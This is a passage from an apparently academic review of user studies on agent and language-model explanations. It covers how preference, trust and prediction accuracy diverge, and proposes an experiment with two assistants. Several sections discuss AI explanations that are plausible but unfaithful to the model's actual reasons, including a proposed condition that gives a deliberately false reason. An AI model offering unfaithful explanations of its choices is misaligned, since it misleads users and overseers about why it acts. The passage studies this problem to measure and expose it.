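Shvo and colleagues reported the largest improvement, in a study where 40 people recruited online played members of an emergency team. In the first scenario, the researchers misinformed participants about where the supply tent was, and none of them chose the correct one of the base's four ends to visit for a medical kit. After a virtual assistant told them where the tent really was, all 40 went to the right place.

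In the second scenario, a teammate also needed a kit but believed that the tent was still in its old location. The participants planned to send the teammate a message, not knowing that the teammate's communication device was broken. At first, 5 per cent of them correctly predicted where the teammate would go. After the assistant told them about the device, 95 per cent predicted correctly.

The first result shows little more than that people will act on an answer an assistant gives them. For the second, participants had to work out that the message would not arrive, so the teammate would keep the false belief and go to the wrong end of the base. Most people can evidently reason about a nested belief once they have the missing fact.

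However, the scores before the explanation are a poor baseline. Guessing among four locations would be right 25 per cent of the time, and participants did worse because the researchers had misled them. The study also had no control group that heard some other true fact, or all the facts at once, so it can't show that the planner's choice of what to say was better than a less selective one. Shvo and colleagues had what they call a "modest" objective, which was to show that the messages contain useful information.

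Chakraborti and colleagues gave listeners a harder task in the other half of their 2019 study. Playing the commander outside the building, 27 participants saw the robot's plan for each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best route or just one that worked. Before judging, they could ask for an explanation, which was a full list of differences, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. Some plans needed less explanation or none, because the robot had adapted them to the commander's map.

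Participants in the study played a game with money at stake. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation, but could skip a map without penalty. To discourage guessing, the researchers also warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, though the game included no such plan.

Participants who asked for an explanation mostly judged the plan correctly, whichever kind they received. A judgment counted as correct if it followed from the explanation, even if the explanation left something out and the conclusion therefore differed from the truth. On a few maps, for example, a plan patch could not prove that the robot's plan was the best, so the researchers counted "it works" as the right answer, even when the plan was the best one on the robot's map.

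The results also cover only the people who asked, who may have been more careful than the rest. The analysis does not compare them with people who judged the same plans without help.

According to the theory, people should ask for an explanation when the robot's plan looks worse than another plan on their own map, and only then. But participants did not ask in about 40 per cent of the cases where they should have, and asked in about a third of those where the robot's plan was the best on their map.

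The scoring makes the missing requests for explanations more surprising. A participant who judges at once and is right with probability *c* earns 50*c* − 20(1 − *c*) points on average. One who first asks for an explanation that settles the matter earns 50 − 5 = 45. Asking is therefore worthwhile for anyone less than about 93 per cent sure, even without the threatened penalty. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that participants often failed to notice that a better route existed on their map. Some may also have been wrongly confident that the robot had made a detour. In either case, not asking for an explanation is weak evidence that a user understands the plan.

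The unnecessary requests matter for explicable planning, which aims for plans that need no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to their scoring, which encouraged participants to play cautiously. Participants also knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs, so they had reason to wonder whether a plan that looked good to them really was.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

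In newer work, researchers study whether a language model's explanation of its reasons helps people predict how it would answer a changed question. They call this measure of an explanation's usefulness counterfactual simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026) tested it with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

The volunteers saw a yes/no question on general knowledge and GPT-4's answer to it. They predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then did this again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer also shown. Language models generated some of the related questions, and the researchers created the others by following a pattern, such as adding background facts or replacing the key term.

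| Related question | Correct without explanation, % | Correct with explanation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replaces the key term | 76 | 80 |
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |

After people read the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their overall accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. On two kinds of question, they were right less than half the time both before and after. Hong and Roth report in their abstract that explanations "consistently" improve people's accuracy, which is too strong a claim for gains this small and uneven.

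With 100 questions of each kind, the overall gain is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Confirming a true gain of two percentage points in an experiment with separate groups would take roughly 9,000 answers per group. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, but some of that rise may come from considering a question for the second time. The size of this effect is unknown because no group considered the questions twice without an explanation.

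The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but were of little use when the new question changed a condition they had not mentioned. Some explanations seem to have misled people. One volunteer noted that the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer.

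They also asked two language models to make the same kind of predictions. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. These averages include explanations from two other models, so they are not strictly comparable with the human result. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent expected by chance. A developer who used language models as stand-ins for users could easily overestimate how much an explanation helps.

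GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models' explanations may be better or worse guides to their behaviour. A yes/no question on general knowledge also does not involve a plan or a belief about the person asking.

### Which explanations people prefer

In preference studies, people choose among several explanations of the same action. Nashed, Goldman and colleagues ran one of the larger studies, with 189 participants from the United States and Canada. Participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations of what the car did. All seven used the same sentence template, but four came from the researchers' causal method and three from older methods that select reasons by rules of thumb.

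| Place | What the explanation cites | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | the current situation | causal |
| 1–2 | future states and their values | causal |
| 3 | the current situation | older |
| 4–5 | rewards | causal |
| 4–5 | how likely an action is to have each result | causal |
| 6 | rewards | older |
| 7 | how likely an action is to have each result | older |

For each type of reason that both kinds of method can cite, people preferred the causal version. The ranking was much the same across ages, genders and driving habits. But people preferred the older method's account of the situation to causal accounts of rewards or probabilities, so the subject of the explanation also mattered. This is mildly encouraging for explanations that cite beliefs, because the planner's representation of the situation is what it believes about the world.

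It's less clear that people preferred the causal explanations because they were causal. In the researchers' example, the older method explains a lane change by saying the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation adds that the car would have hit something in that lane within 2 seconds and that the right lane was empty. Most people would probably choose the second explanation, but it also gives three reasons instead of one. To test whether causality itself matters, a study would have to compare explanations with the same number of reasons.

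The lowest-ranked method, published by Wang and colleagues in 2016, explains a robot's actions by the likelihood of events or by the robot's levels of belief. Nashed, Goldman and colleagues point to research showing that people are poor at using such numbers. However, the explanations used for this method in the study described the likely results of actions, so its low rank is weak evidence against having a robot report how sure it is about its present situation.

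In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) tested which kinds of reasons people want a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent to give for its actions. Participants imagined that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. They rated and ranked five explanations built from different combinations of beliefs, desires, valuings and links. A link states which later step an action makes possible.

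The researchers used the rankings to estimate how each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. One can convert these odds into the chance that people would prefer an explanation with that element to an otherwise identical one without it.

| Element | Example | Odds multiplied by | Chance of beating the same explanation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing | the bus is quicker than walking, and the assistant believes that speed matters most to the user | 11.0 | 92% |
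| Belief | no bicycle was available, but money was | 2.3 | 69% |
| Desire | the assistant wanted to let the user catch the bus | 1.7 | 63% |
| Link | the user needed a ticket to take the bus | 0.31 | 24% |

Participants' favourite explanation combined beliefs with the valuing, even though it was longer than an explanation giving only one of these. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore advise against limiting explanations to a single reason, as some earlier systems did. They are more cautious about links because only the longest of the five explanations contained one, so participants may have objected to its length rather than to the link.

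The large effect of valuings also needs careful interpretation. The example in the table includes both a comparison with walking and a belief about what the user cares about, and either could explain its popularity. The beliefs alone don't fully answer the user's question, because they rule out cycling and make the bus possible, but the user could still have walked. An explanation that cited a belief about rain or a sore foot would also have given a reason not to walk, and might have done much better. The study therefore supports telling users what the assistant thinks matters to them, but it is a poor test of whether values explain choices better than beliefs do.

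### Trust in the agent

Trust is even harder to attribute to an explanation. Most of the commanders in Chakraborti and colleagues' game found the robot's explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the robot also never proposed a plan that could not work, which alone may have raised their trust, and the study had no comparison group without explanations.

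Winikoff and Sidorenko asked participants to rate a statement that they trusted the assistant because it could explain its behaviour in a relevant way. This wording assumes that any trust comes from the explanations. Participants rated the statement only once, after seeing all five explanations, so the ratings can't show which explanations built trust.

Participants' answers about the assistant correlated moderately with their general trust in technology (0.46, with 74 people). Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging because it means explanations could still make a difference. But the remaining variation could come from many other things, such as whether people minded an assistant spending their money. They also argue that the assistant cannot have influenced participants' general trust because the survey measured that first, but their description of the procedure places the general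 trust questions after the ones about the assistant.

Winikoff's 2026 experiment, with the pancake-making robot and the search-and-rescue drone, provides a better comparison because it also tested giving no explanation. In the 104 responses he analysed, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but not clearly more than no explanation. In two scenarios, full explanations were associated with less confidence in the system.

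A full explanation sometimes lowered listeners' confidence, possibly because it gave them more statements to doubt. Neither of the two preference studies could have found this, because all their participants received explanations. Those studies could show which explanation people preferred, but not whether it was better than no explanation.

More trust is also not always a good result. If assistant A misread a message about someone else's ankle, a good explanation would make the user trust its route less. If a study presents only sound plans, researchers can't tell whether an explanation helps people judge a plan or makes them accept any plan.

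### Why preference, trust and understanding come apart

Suppose that A recommends the lift to everyone, but tells a user that it did so "because of your sprained ankle". The user is likely to prefer this explanation to none, to trust A for remembering the injury, and to feel that the choice makes sense. The route is also fine. The error in the explanation shows only when someone asks the user what A will recommend once the ankle has healed, because the user will predict the stairs and A will still recommend the lift.

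Each measure can therefore produce a good score for an explanation that taught the listener nothing true about the agent's reasons.

| Measure | What can raise the score by itself |
|---|---|
| Preference | more detail, or a better fit with what the listener already thinks |
| Trust | good results, or a general liking for technology |
| Self-rated understanding | fluent wording, or a second look at the same case |
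| Task success | being told the answer |
| Prediction | new cases so similar that the agent does the same thing again |

People's preferences among explanations depend on what they can see, and they can rarely see how the agent made its choice. In the driving study, participants could check that the right lane was empty, but not that this was why the car changed lanes. Most people judge an explanation by whether it would be a good reason for the action, so a justification can satisfy them even if it played no part in the agent's choice.

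People tend to feel more confident when an explanation seems more complete. Hong and Roth's volunteers felt surer after reading an explanation, even though the extra information was often irrelevant to the new question. Similarly, people found the explanations from Fouilhé and colleagues' conversational planning system more helpful than fixed templates, but made equally good plans with either.

Asking people to predict an agent's decisions in new cases comes closest to measuring whether they have understood the agent's reasons, provided the cases are well chosen. If the new cases resemble the old one, people can do well by expecting the same decision. This was true of many of Hong and Roth's easier questions, where volunteers scored about 80 per cent without any explanation. To predict well, people also have to be able to reason from what they have learned. Someone may understand that A is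 worried about the ankle and still misjudge how small the risk would have to be for A to choose the stairs.

### A test for explanations that cite a difference in beliefs

None of these studies compares an explanation that cites a difference between two agents' beliefs with one that doesn't. Researchers could do so using the version of the station example in which A has read the message about the ankle and checked that the lift works, and B has done neither. Participants would see both recommendations and the journey times, and each would receive one of four explanations from A at random:

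| Group | What A tells the user |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "Take the lift." |
| Irrelevant difference | "I checked that the lift works, and the other assistant didn't." |
| A's belief only | "You wrote that you had sprained your ankle." |
| Relevant difference | "You wrote that you had sprained your ankle. The other assistant hadn't read that, so it assumed you could manage the stairs." |

All four statements are true. The exchange test showed that the disagreement about the lift did not affect either choice, so the irrelevant difference controls for the effect of hearing any reason at all. Comparing the last two groups would show whether mentioning B helps. The researchers would have to keep the explanations about equally long, for instance by adding a harmless detail to the shorter ones.

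Participants would then predict what the assistants would do in new circumstances:

| New circumstance | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| B reads the message but does not check the lift | lift |
| B checks the lift but does not read the message | stairs |
| A learns that the lift may be out of order | lift |
| A learns that the ankle has healed | stairs |

Someone who always answered "lift" would get half of these right, so a high score requires some idea of which belief matters. People who were told about the irrelevant difference should do especially badly on the second question. An explanation of the relevant difference should help most with the two questions about B, if it works as intended.

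The study should also include two assistants that disagree because of their values, such as A and an assistant that cares little about sparing the user a struggle on the stairs. Otherwise, people could do well by assuming that every disagreement comes from missing information. A's information should sometimes be wrong so that the study can measure trust properly. In one version, the message could be about a friend's ankle, and the user would know this. A good explanation should then lead more people to reject the lift, while leaving them just as willing to take it when the message is about them.

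The researchers should ask each participant which route they had expected before asking for predictions, since an explanation can fail merely because it compares the plan with a route the participant hadn't expected. Preference, trust and confidence are still worth recording in the same people, as this would show whether the most confident participants also predict best.

Such a study would need more people than most of those above. A comparison of two groups needs about 350 independent answers in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60 to 70 per cent. Because four predictions from one person are not independent, the safest plan is about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in total.

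With language-model agents, the researchers would first have to establish what caused the choice by deleting the message and running the agent many times. They could then give an additional group a plausible but false reason, and tell participants about it afterwards. If this group liked its explanation as much as the others but made worse predictions, that would be direct evidence that people's approval of an explanation does not depend on whether it is faithful.
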